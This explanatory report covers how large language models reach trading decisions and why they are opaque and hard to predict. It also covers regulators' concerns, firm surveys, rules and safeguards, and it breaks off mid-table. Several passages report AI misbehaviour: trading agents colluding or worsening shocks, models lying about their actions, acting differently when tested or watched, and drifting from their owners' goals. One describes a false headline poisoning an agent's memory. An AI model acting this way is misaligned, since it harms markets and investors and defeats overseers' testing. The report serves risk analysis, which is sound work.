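# Large language models in financial trading: why their decisions are hard to explain and to predict in new market conditions

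## How a language model comes to make a trading decision

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It computes which fragment of text is likely to follow a given passage, and it can repeat this step to write an essay, a computer program or an instruction to sell shares. Banks, funds and private investors have begun to use LLMs to interpret news, suggest trades and in some cases place them. A trading agent is a program that chooses and places orders with little or no human approval. In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood began offering its roughly 29 million customers trading agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

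Nobody has a usable account of what inside a language model produced a given order (opacity). It is also hard to predict what the model will do with a given input, especially in a market unlike those of the past (unpredictability). People often confuse these two problems, which are easier to tell apart after following one decision from input to order.

### From headline to order

Suppose a fund holds 1,000 shares in Halden Motors, a fictional van maker, and the fund's software receives the headline "Halden Motors recalls 40,000 vans, keeps profit forecast". The software pastes the headline into a prompt, along with the size of the holding, the cash available, some recent prices and an instruction to answer buy, hold or sell.

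The model's software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "profit" is usually one token, while "Halden" may become two or three. Each token then becomes a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a small model, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. The list that the model computes for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

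new hidden state = old hidden state + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term adds information from earlier tokens, so the state at "forecast" can reflect the recall. The feed-forward term depends only on the state at that position. According to earlier research, the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an invented example, the probabilities for the Halden prompt are 50% for "sell", 30% for "hold" and 20% for "buy". These are probabilities of the next piece of text, so 50% for "sell" is not a forecast that the shares have an even chance of falling.

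A sampling program now draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

which amounts to raising each of the original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. For the Halden headline this gives:

| Temperature | Sell | Hold | Buy |
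|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs on the same headline would produce about fifty sales and twenty purchases. At a temperature near zero, all hundred would produce sales. The ranking of the three words is the same in every row, so a low temperature makes the answer more repeatable but not better.

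Users cannot always lower the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's model, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, shows an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default value of 1. Identical inputs also don't guarantee identical decisions in practice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, lists this as one way these agents differ from older trading algorithms.

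The one-word answer is also a simplification, because many current models first write out a long passage of reasoning, often hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model samples each token in the same way, then adds it to the text from which it computes the next one. If an early sentence happens to focus on the cost of the recall, "sell" may end up with a probability of 80%, but if it focuses on the unchanged forecast, "hold" may end up as the most likely answer. Such a model has a separate set of three probabilities for each line of reasoning it might produce, rather than a single set for the headline.

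The model's final output is text, such as "SELL 400". Ordinary software parses it, checks it against the fund's limits and sends an order to a broker. This software can introduce its own errors, for example by treating 400 as a number of dollars instead of shares. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the whole process as a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, in which market outcomes feed back into the next round.

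An agent with memory can place an order because of information it received days earlier. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case in which an agent receives a false headline, "NVDA upgraded", on the first day. Its memory then holds a note that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is positive, and it buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 more on the fifth. Someone who examined only the fifth day's news would not find the reason for the second purchase.

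### Signal, adviser and agent

The same language model can fill three roles in trading, which differ in how directly its output leads to a trade. In the most limited role, it supplies a signal. It gives each headline a score, say from −1 to 1, and a conventional program combines the score with other data and decides whether to trade. As an adviser, the model recommends what to do and a person decides. As an agent, it places orders without a person's approval.

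A single setting can determine whether a model advises a customer or trades on their behalf. Robinhood's customers give instructions in plain English, from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to standing instructions to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers approve each order by default, whereas Roberts describes approval as opt-in. Either way, customers can let the agent trade alone from a separate account that they fund. Bulusu's *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (2026) reported in October that Interactive Brokers, another large broker, also lets outside AI platforms submit orders without approval of each trade.

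Customer approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the customer can see the proposed order and any explanation the model has written, but not the computation that produced them.

### Where the information comes from, and why nobody can look it up

Everything the model adds to the Halden prompt comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes company reports, market commentary and accounts of past crashes. They then adjust the weights further using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards, mostly to change how the model responds, though this can also add facts. The facts and relationships stored in the weights after training are the model's embedded knowledge.

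The prompt, and any documents a search tool adds to it, supply a different kind of information, which a firm can log and read afterwards. An order to sell Halden might rest on the words "recalls 40,000 vans" in the prompt, on a general association in the weights between recalls and falling share prices, or on both. The word "sell" is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which of these the order rests on.

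The knowledge embedded in a model also has a cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Vendors usually publish this date, but measurements often disagree with it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated American facts, such as inflation figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Its scores excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, although Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked 15 models which way the market had gone after a given date, and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the vendors' dates. The two results differ partly because the tests count different things as knowledge. A model may have plenty of text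 about the summer of 2022 in its training data and still fail to pick out the inflation figure for that June. The cutoff is therefore better thought of as a period over which the model's knowledge thins out.

Asking a model whether it knows a fact does not reliably show whether it does. In the same tests by Qian and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that counted, but chose an answer labelled as known only 38% of the time. When it chose the label for not knowing, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing.

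One can also inspect the model directly, but its weights are not organized like a database, which keeps each fact as a record at an address. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the weights hold measurable information about the training text, but not in separate, addressable entries. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva tested the database comparison in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026). At over a hundred points during a model's training, they asked it about the same simple facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact that appeared in one format should have appeared in any other that the model could already handle. In 47.9% of the testable cases it did not. In a second experiment, they searched finished models for small groups of components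 that mattered to one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its target by between 29% and 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts, by no more than 8%.

Hochman and colleagues worked out which layers a model needs to recall a fact, such as when it completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". For most facts, no single layer was enough, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one backup route through a different set of layers, so blocking one route would not remove them.

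Both studies tested fairly small open models on textbook facts. Trading decisions more often depend on loose relationships, such as how a company's shares respond to a product recall when its profit forecast is unchanged, and there is little reason to expect models to store these more neatly than facts. Superposition is a further complication. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a layer representing more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron helps represent many things. Researchers now disagree about how common this is.

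Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, built a database of 100 million statements by questioning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at length, at a cost of $14,000. Readers can browse the database, which includes false statements as well as true ones. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool built on the same method, describes its output as a lower bound on what a model contains, because differently worded questions can bring out different facts. Even a complete list would not show which entries contributed to the sale of Halden.

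### How LLMs differ from older trading models

Trading firms used machine learning long before LLMs. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how high-frequency traders and systematic hedge funds moved from classical statistics to decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and to neural networks. The firms mostly build these models themselves and train them on market data to predict prices. Much of the official concern about AI in trading started from models of this type, including the concerns in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Not all of these concerns apply to LLMs in the same way.

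As with neural networks trained on price data, risk managers may not understand why an LLM holds a position. Unfamiliar markets are also a concern for both, but for different reasons. The Bank of England attributes the danger for neural networks to a shortage of good price data, which can lead them to perform unexpectedly when volatility or market structure changes. LLMs are trained on far more material, including many accounts of the 1929 and 1987 crashes, but more accounts of the same crash don't provide examples of different ones.

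The concern that many traders will take the same positions is stronger for LLMs than for networks trained on prices. Price-trained networks might become similar over time, but LLM users often rent the same model from one of a few vendors. The concern that a network will learn to make market shocks worse because shocks are profitable applies less directly to LLMs. It is about systems that learn by trial and error with profit as the reward, and a general-purpose LLM isn't trained that way unless someone adds such training, as some researchers now do.

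Ren and colleagues argue that oversight of conventional algorithms assumes that the logic is written down, that the system's only memory is the firm's own books, and that an approved version keeps behaving the same way until someone changes it. Neural networks trained on prices already strained the first assumption. LLM agents also break the other two, because they keep notes between sessions and a vendor can update a hosted model even if the trading firm changes nothing.

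### Opacity, unpredictability and new markets

Hall points out that people are predictable when others understand their reactions, which doesn't require reading their synapses. Colleagues can often say how a trader will react to a bad jobs report, for example, even though the trader's brain is opaque to them. An LLM could be predictable in the same way. If a firm ran ten thousand headlines about product recalls through its model and the output was "sell" 95% of the time, the firm would have good grounds for forecasting the model's response to the next one, even with no idea how the model produced its outputs.

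Anyone can read a rule such as "sell half the holding if the price falls 5% in a day" and predict what it will do, even on a day unlike any other. But they cannot tell from the rule whether selling will turn out to be a good idea. In a new market, the rule may do exactly what everyone expected and still be ruinous, for example if thousands of others follow it and no buyers remain. With an LLM, both the action and its result may be unknown in advance.

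Random sampling is a lesser reason that a model's trading decisions are hard to predict. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word, but a firm may still not know which word that will be for a kind of headline it has never tested. Testing can show how the model responds to familiar inputs even if no one understands how it works. The model's opacity becomes a problem with unfamiliar inputs, because there are few or no test cases and predicting the output would require knowing how the model arrives at it.

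Novel market conditions are situations unlike those in a model's training data or tests. Three past episodes show what such conditions can look like. In 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt. Hall notes that the fund's risk calculations left out the volatile markets of 1987. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to raise cash and sold even US government bonds, whose prices usually rise in a panic. In September 2022, after the British government announced unfunded tax cuts, the prices of its bonds (gilts) fell so fast that pension funds had to sell more of them to meet cash calls, until the Bank of England began buying gilts.

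Whether market conditions are novel depends on the model. Any current LLM has been trained on text that covers all three episodes at length, including their causes and outcomes, so they are not novel to it in the way they were to the traders and programs of the time.

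## What regulators fear, what firms report and which rules apply

Much of the official concern about AI in trading comes from the Bank of England, whose Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The concern was hypothetical at first. In his May 2024 speech, Hall said that the risks he described came from possible future systems and that he was not seeing them in the market. By November 2026 the committee was citing real incidents with AI agents, though it linked them mainly to cyber attacks and technical failures.

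### How one firm's unexplained trade could hurt a whole market

A risk manager has to judge how much the firm could lose on each position and when to get out. If a human trader bought shares in Halden Motors because the recall looked cheap, the manager knows that news of a larger recall would undermine the purchase. But if a neural network bought the shares and nobody knows why, the manager can't tell which news would undermine it. In its April 2025 report, the Bank of England warns that firms could take risks they don't properly understand, and find in a crisis that they had measured their exposures wrongly.

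The firm might accept this if it had watched the model trade through every kind of market, but the data for such a test rarely exists. A year of one-minute prices for an American share contains about 98,000 observations, and if the year was calm, none of them comes from a crisis. The Bank's report, which draws on talks with high-frequency traders and hedge funds, adds that the problem is worse when a network trades on its own. Such a network must also learn when to act, how much to buy, how other traders will respond and how much risk the firm will tolerate, so it needs far more good data than one that only predicts a price. Plenty of price history exists for shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives, but not for many other markets.

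Suppose ten funds each use a model with a 1-in-20 chance of misreading a particular shock. If the models err independently, the chance that at least five misread it is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten funds rent the same model and get the same answer, the chance is 1 in 20. For real funds, the chance is somewhere in between, because funds that share a model give it different prompts and data, while competing vendors train their models on much of the same text.

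Borrowing makes a shared mistake worse. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of bonds, paid for with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans. If the price falls by 5%, the bonds are worth £95 million and the fund's own stake halves to £5 million. To return to its original borrowing ratio, it must sell £45 million of bonds. One fund can do this without much effect on the price, but if many funds hold the same bonds, their sales push the price down further and force another round of selling. According to the Bank's report, firms may leave this collective effect out of their own calculations. The report adds that when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked people in the industry about the risks of generative AI in capital markets, they named herding and market concentration most often.

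The idea that similar models could endanger a market predates current LLMs. In 2020, Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey argued that wide use of deep learning could make the financial system more fragile, and that rules from an earlier era would probably be inadequate.

### Val and Flo

Hall distinguishes two ways a trading network can go wrong. Model failure is when the network doesn't do what its owners asked, and model misspecification is when it does, but the request turns out to be a mistake.

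His example of failure comes from image recognition. In 2014 researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified the animal as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in market prices might likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see that the network is wrong about the panda, but a manager would struggle to tell whether the new trading signal was an error or reflected a real pattern too complicated for people to follow.

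To illustrate misspecification, Hall uses the old story of a factory owner who tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine consumes the world's resources doing so. A trading agent could cause a similar problem without being superintelligent. If a fund tells its agent to cut losses quickly, the agent may sell on a day when there are few buyers and cause most of the loss through its own sales.

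Hall next imagines two trading programs. The first, "Val", looks for assets whose market price differs from their fair value. Its developers train it on past prices and financial documents, then refine it by having people choose between pairs of its responses. LLM developers use the same technique. Hall points out that developers use it because they can't write down exactly what they want, so nobody knows exactly what goal the system ends up with.

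Val outperforms human traders during a long calm period, so investors move their money to it and its human rivals leave. Prices become more accurate, but the market becomes more fragile. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, so funds borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall, who entered the business in the 1990s, compares this with the rise of Long-Term Capital Management. Val might then behave erratically because of a flaw in its training, or fail to adapt to a change in the market. Retraining it on recent data could help, but neural networks that learn quickly from new data can overwrite what they learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

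The second program, "Flo", studies other traders instead of companies. If it predicts that a pension fund will keep selling a share, it sells too, even when the share is already cheap. Flo learns by trial and error among similar programs, with profit as its reward. Hall worries that such programs could learn to collude without being told to, as some had already done in simulated markets. Flo could also learn that turmoil is profitable and begin to make shocks worse, and its trades on an ordinary day would not reveal this.

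An LLM that judges companies from news and financial statements is closer to Val, though its training text contains many stories of traders who made fortunes in a panic. Hall suggests training systems like Flo on the regulator's rule book, much as Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution. Testers would then have to find out whether the program had learned to obey the rules or only to avoid getting caught breaking them.

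### Why a simplified explanation is not enough

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 81% of firms using AI said they used some method to explain their models. One of the most popular was the Shapley value, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Hall objects to relying on such methods, arguing that one simplified account can fit several models that behave differently.

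A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take the headline from the previous section, in which Halden Motors recalls 40,000 vans and keeps its profit forecast, and two invented models that give these probabilities of selling:

| What the headline mentions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Recall only | 60% | 80% |
| Forecast only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

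The Shapley value of the recall is the average of the difference it makes when it comes first and the difference it makes when the forecast is already there:

value of recall = ½ × [(recall only − neither) + (both − forecast only)]

For model A this is ½ × (40 + 40), and for model B it is ½ × (60 + 20), so both come to 40 percentage points. The same calculation for the forecast gives −10 for both models. A manager who asked why each model gave a 50% chance of selling would therefore be told in both cases that the recall added 40 points to the starting figure of 20 and the forecast took away 10. But when a company announces a recall and gives no forecast, model B is much more likely than model A to sell. News of an unchanged forecast on its own makes model A less likely to sell and model B more likely.

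A fund could find this particular difference by testing the other headlines. But it can't test every combination of thousands of possible inputs, and the untested ones include those that appear only in a new kind of market. Hall concludes that managers need to understand more than a simplified account of their model. He argues that a firm chooses to use a complex model instead of a simple one, and that the manager is responsible if the difference between the two causes harm.

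He also describes a less dangerous practice, in which firms use deep learning to look for trading signals and then build those signals into conventional programs. He understood some firms to be doing this already. A firm could use an LLM in the same way, asking it to propose a rule that staff can read and test before the firm trades on it.

### How the official position has changed

In October 2025 Hall gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, the British MPs who oversee financial policy. In his view, AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said the job was to monitor whether adoption was growing as expected and to look for risks nobody had thought of. If the Bank of England became concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

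The MPs later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the letter cited scenario analysis, simulations and planned tests of herding by AI agents. This work answers the charge of inactivity, but it is all research and imposed no new requirements on trading firms.

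In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents responded alike to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners set. She argued that authorities now need to know whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

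In September the FPC said technology was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined, according to Popowicz (2026) in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price, and it depends on someone being willing to take the other side. Hall's evidence a year earlier was about the risk at that time, while his November warning was about what agents could do, so the two don't contradict each other.

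The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to align and control AI agents, singly and in groups. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. The committee looked at what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). LLMs would be entering markets where many traders already hold the same positions. In the Bank's report, the best recent example of such crowding, which doesn't depend on LLMs, is that hedge funds in many countries had used borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds, and helped push up French borrowing costs when they cut their positions.

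Officials also think AI could make markets safer in some ways. The Bank of England's 2025 report says that better use of data could improve risk management, so that a fall in prices would catch fewer indebted funds unprepared. Faster analysis could bring new information into prices sooner. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has pointed out that investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, and that more varied portfolios are less likely to move together.

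These hopes and fears rest on opposite assumptions about whether AI makes traders more alike. Hall accepts that programs like Val could differ as much as people do, for example if their owners train them on different data or for different time horizons, but he suspects this won't last. Human traders disagree partly because none of them can take in all the available information, and their disagreement means that some will buy when others sell. Once the industry agrees on the best kind of model, he reasons, investors will have little reason to pay for a different one. He thinks it quite possible that AI will make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later. If so, we could infer little about the later years from reassuring evidence in the early ones.

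### What firms report

The Bank and the FCA published their latest survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

Most of these agents have little freedom. 80% of the firms used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or planned to do so in the coming year.

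It is tempting to compare these answers with the 2024 survey, especially as the figure of 2% appears in both. But the two surveys often count different things:

| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 118 firms | 196 firms, 105 of them in full |
| Using AI | 75% of firms | 86% of firms |
| Highest level of autonomy | 2% of AI use cases | 2% of the 105 firms |
| Understanding | 46% of firms using or planning to use AI had only a partial understanding of it; 34% claimed a complete one | 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of important systems from outside suppliers |
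| Systems from outside suppliers | 33% of AI use cases | 39% of AI systems |

The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the two results of 2% don't show that autonomy stood still. A firm with fifty uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would have added one case in fifty to the first figure but counted in full towards the second. The questions about understanding also differed. In 2024 firms described all the AI they used, including models they had built themselves, and the Bank of England found that outside suppliers' models were the main reason for partial understanding. The later figure covers only suppliers' systems, so a lower number was to be expected.

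That later figure still matters for LLMs because most firms rent them. It comes from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. The same account reports that 81% of firms relied mainly on their suppliers' own assurances about safety. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Many firms therefore depend on outsiders for their most important systems, and few say they understand those systems well.

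The survey has other weaknesses. It was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, and firms reported on their own use of AI. A trading firm with an unusually advanced agent has commercial reasons not to take part, and a manager may not know everything that staff do with AI. The regulators warned that changes in the respondents and questions limit comparisons between years. Results can also depend on how "agent" is defined. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, according to Seers (2026), compared with the British figure of 80%.

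Other evidence also suggests that large firms are cautious. 凤凰网 reports that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. But the survey covers regulated firms in Britain, so it can't show what private investors do. It also closed at the end of July, two months before Robinhood offered trading agents to its American customers. Autonomous trading by LLMs could grow quickly among individuals without much change in the official figures for firms.

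### What existing rules demand

British regulators oversee AI through their existing rules and have not written special ones for it (Inside Global Tech, *AI in FS*, 2026). The main rules require a firm to test a model, limit the damage it can do and make somebody answerable for it, but none requires the firm to explain every output.

Banks must manage model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out principles for this in 2023 (SS1/23). A bank should list its models, rank them by risk and have each one checked by people who did not build it. A model that is hard to interpret can receive a higher risk rating and therefore closer checks. If the checks expose a weakness, the bank can restrict the model's use or hold a margin for error. The principles apply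 to models built with any technology, and the PRA planned to refine them in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

The American approach goes back to guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, issued in 2011. It divided the checking of a model into three parts: assessing whether the design made sense, monitoring the model in use and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. The first part is nearly impossible when a bank rents an LLM, because the bank can't see the weights or the training data. For models whose suppliers keep their methods secret, the regulators told banks to rely more on testing. But comparing outputs with outcomes works best when there are many outcomes, and none exist for a new kind of market until it occurs.

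The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings with the authorities in late 2025, firms discussed how cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI. The firms wanted clearer expectations about testing and results. A bank that rents an LLM can examine little beyond its results, and those results stop being a reliable guide once the vendor updates the model.

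Britain also makes individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named manager answers personally for each important area of a firm. The manager can't use a model's complexity as an excuse, which is why Hall's point about choosing complex models matters in practice. After her June speech, Breeden said that a human must be responsible for AI models, according to 信報's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report. She compared the models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. Personal accountability gives managers a strong reason to keep agents away from trading, which may partly explain the low figures in the survey, but it doesn't make an agent's next order easier to predict for managers who do use one.

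Rules on algorithmic trading deal with the orders themselves. Since 2018, European Union rules, which Britain kept when it left, have required firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, size and number of their orders and to have a kill switch that can cancel all outstanding orders at once. In the United States, brokers have had to run similar checks since the early 2010s on orders that customers send to an exchange through them. These controls work equally well on an LLM, because an order for ten million shares breaches a limit of ten thousand whatever the reason for it.

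Order checks and kill switches are less effective against orders that look normal. If an agent sells 400 Halden shares every few minutes for a bad reason, each order may pass every check. Someone then has to notice the pattern and decide whether to use the kill switch. That person faces the question Hall raised about the panda, whether the model is wrong or has detected something people have missed. If the agent has already bought £50 million of gilts, the fund still owns them after the agent is stopped, and staff must decide what to do with holdings they didn't choose.

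Finally, firms must stress-test their trading systems. The European rules include a test with twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. This shows whether the computers can handle the load, but very little about how an LLM would trade in a crisis. Hall wants tests of how a model reacts. Testers would look for small changes that cause large shifts in behaviour and for any tendency to make shocks worse, and would repeat the tests in case the model had changed.

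LLMs make some of this easier, because a bank can put the same agent through an invented crisis a thousand times, which it can't do with a human trader. But a simulated crisis contains only what its designers thought of. Breeden also cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so an agent that does well in a test might not do well in a real crisis, even one that closely matches the test.

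### Proposed safeguards for the whole market

Checks within each firm can't deal with a danger that comes from many firms acting together. If fifty funds each sell within their limits, the price may still collapse. Breeden therefore wants to know whether markets need market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Popowicz reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September.

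Circuit breakers, unlike kill switches, respond to prices. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. They stopped trading this way four times in March 2020. Nobody has to know who is selling or why, so circuit breakers would work just as well if the sellers were LLMs.

A kill switch aimed at AI would have to distinguish AI orders from the rest. Exchanges could require firms to label them, but an order from a person who followed an LLM's advice would look like any other human order. The switch could also do harm if AI agents had become important buyers as well as sellers, because stopping them all during a panic would remove many of the trading partners available to humans. Hall's concern about agents and the supply of liquidity applies here too.

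Neither device fits bond markets well. Investors mostly trade government bonds directly with dealers, so no single exchange could halt trading. Two of the three crises described in the previous section, those of March 2020 and September 2022, centred on these bonds.

Other proposals are meant to shape agents' behaviour before a crisis. Breeden suggested that agents could be given public goals, such as market stability, alongside their other aims. A firm could write such a goal into an LLM's prompt today, but it would still need to test whether the model followed the goal when doing so cost the firm money. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that test which features of an agent lead to herding. Breeden said that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic as agents spread, and that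 firms may need more sophisticated ways of assigning control and responsibility.

Shared suppliers are a separate problem. Since late 2024 Britain has had rules for critical third parties, outside companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and the Bank of England's 2025 report says that providers of AI models could come under them. The rules are mainly about keeping services running, so they would matter much more if a vendor's model went offline on a day of heavy trading than if it stayed online and gave every customer the same bad advice. The FSB began consulting in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. It had earlier consulted on publishing more information about traders' combined positions, which could reveal crowding before prices start to fall.

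Authorities can also limit the damage without understanding the models. The Bank's report says that if AI makes traders more alike, existing work on borrowing by hedge funds and similar firms may need to change. In the earlier example, a fund with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans had to sell £45 million of bonds after a 5% fall. If the fund had put up £20 million and borrowed £80 million, it would have had to sell £20 million after the same fall to restore its original ratio of debt to its own money, whichever model had picked the bonds.

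## Why past performance does not settle behaviour in new conditions

A fund considering an LLM will usually look first at the model's record in tests on past markets or in live trading. A good record is much weaker evidence of how the model will do in a new kind of market than in markets like those in the record, partly for reasons that apply to anything that learns from experience, including people.

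### How much worse a model can get

Researchers call a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the damage such a shift can do to a model that gives one of two answers, such as whether a share will rise or fall:

error in new market ≤ error in old market + ½ × divergence + λ

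The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a limited sample.

The error in the old market is how often the model was wrong there. Half the divergence is the largest change, between the old market and the new one, in how often any two models from the same family disagree. A family could be all networks of one design. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, old market plus new, that any single model in the family could achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family does well in both markets, so training on the old one can't be expected to produce a model that works in the new one.

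Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of days in the old market, and λ is 6%. Suppose also that the pair of models in its family whose rate of disagreement changes most disagreed on 2% of days in the old market and disagrees on 40% in the new one, a rise of 38 percentage points. The upper limit on the model's error in the new market is then 10 + 38 + 6 = 54%, which doesn't guarantee that it will do better than a coin toss. The model might still be right nearly every day, because 54% is only the maximum error the theorem allows.

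A firm can measure only the old error before the new market arrives. To estimate the divergence, it needs a sample of days from the new market, but not the right answer for each day. It can train a program to tell new days from old ones, and the better the program does, the larger the divergence. To estimate λ, the firm needs the right answers too. One of Ben-David and colleagues' examples is a spam filter that moves to a new user, whose inbox already holds messages to compare with the old ones, whereas a trader has no data from a crisis before it begins.

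The formula also can't give a useful upper limit for a family of models as flexible as LLMs. Some pair of models in the family will almost certainly agree on every old day and disagree on nearly every new one, which raises the limit to around 100% or more.

### Two rules with the same record

In practice, too, models that agree on familiar data can disagree on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. They trained copies of the same model, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, copies with equivalent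 test scores behaved differently in stress tests. The new conditions alone do not explain these differences, since they should have caused the same defects in every copy.

A trading example needs only two rules, both invented:

- Rule A buys £1 million of bonds after a day when shares fell, and sells £1 million of bonds after a day when shares rose.
- Rule B buys £1 million of bonds after a day when bonds rose, and sells £1 million of bonds after a day when bonds fell.

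Rule A treats bonds as a refuge from falling shares, while rule B follows the trend in bonds. As long as shares and bonds move in opposite directions, the two rules place identical orders:

| Day | Shares | Bonds | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | +0.4% | Buy bonds | Buy bonds |
| Tuesday | +0.8% | −0.3% | Sell bonds | Sell bonds |
| Wednesday | −3.0% | −2.0% | Buy bonds | Sell bonds |

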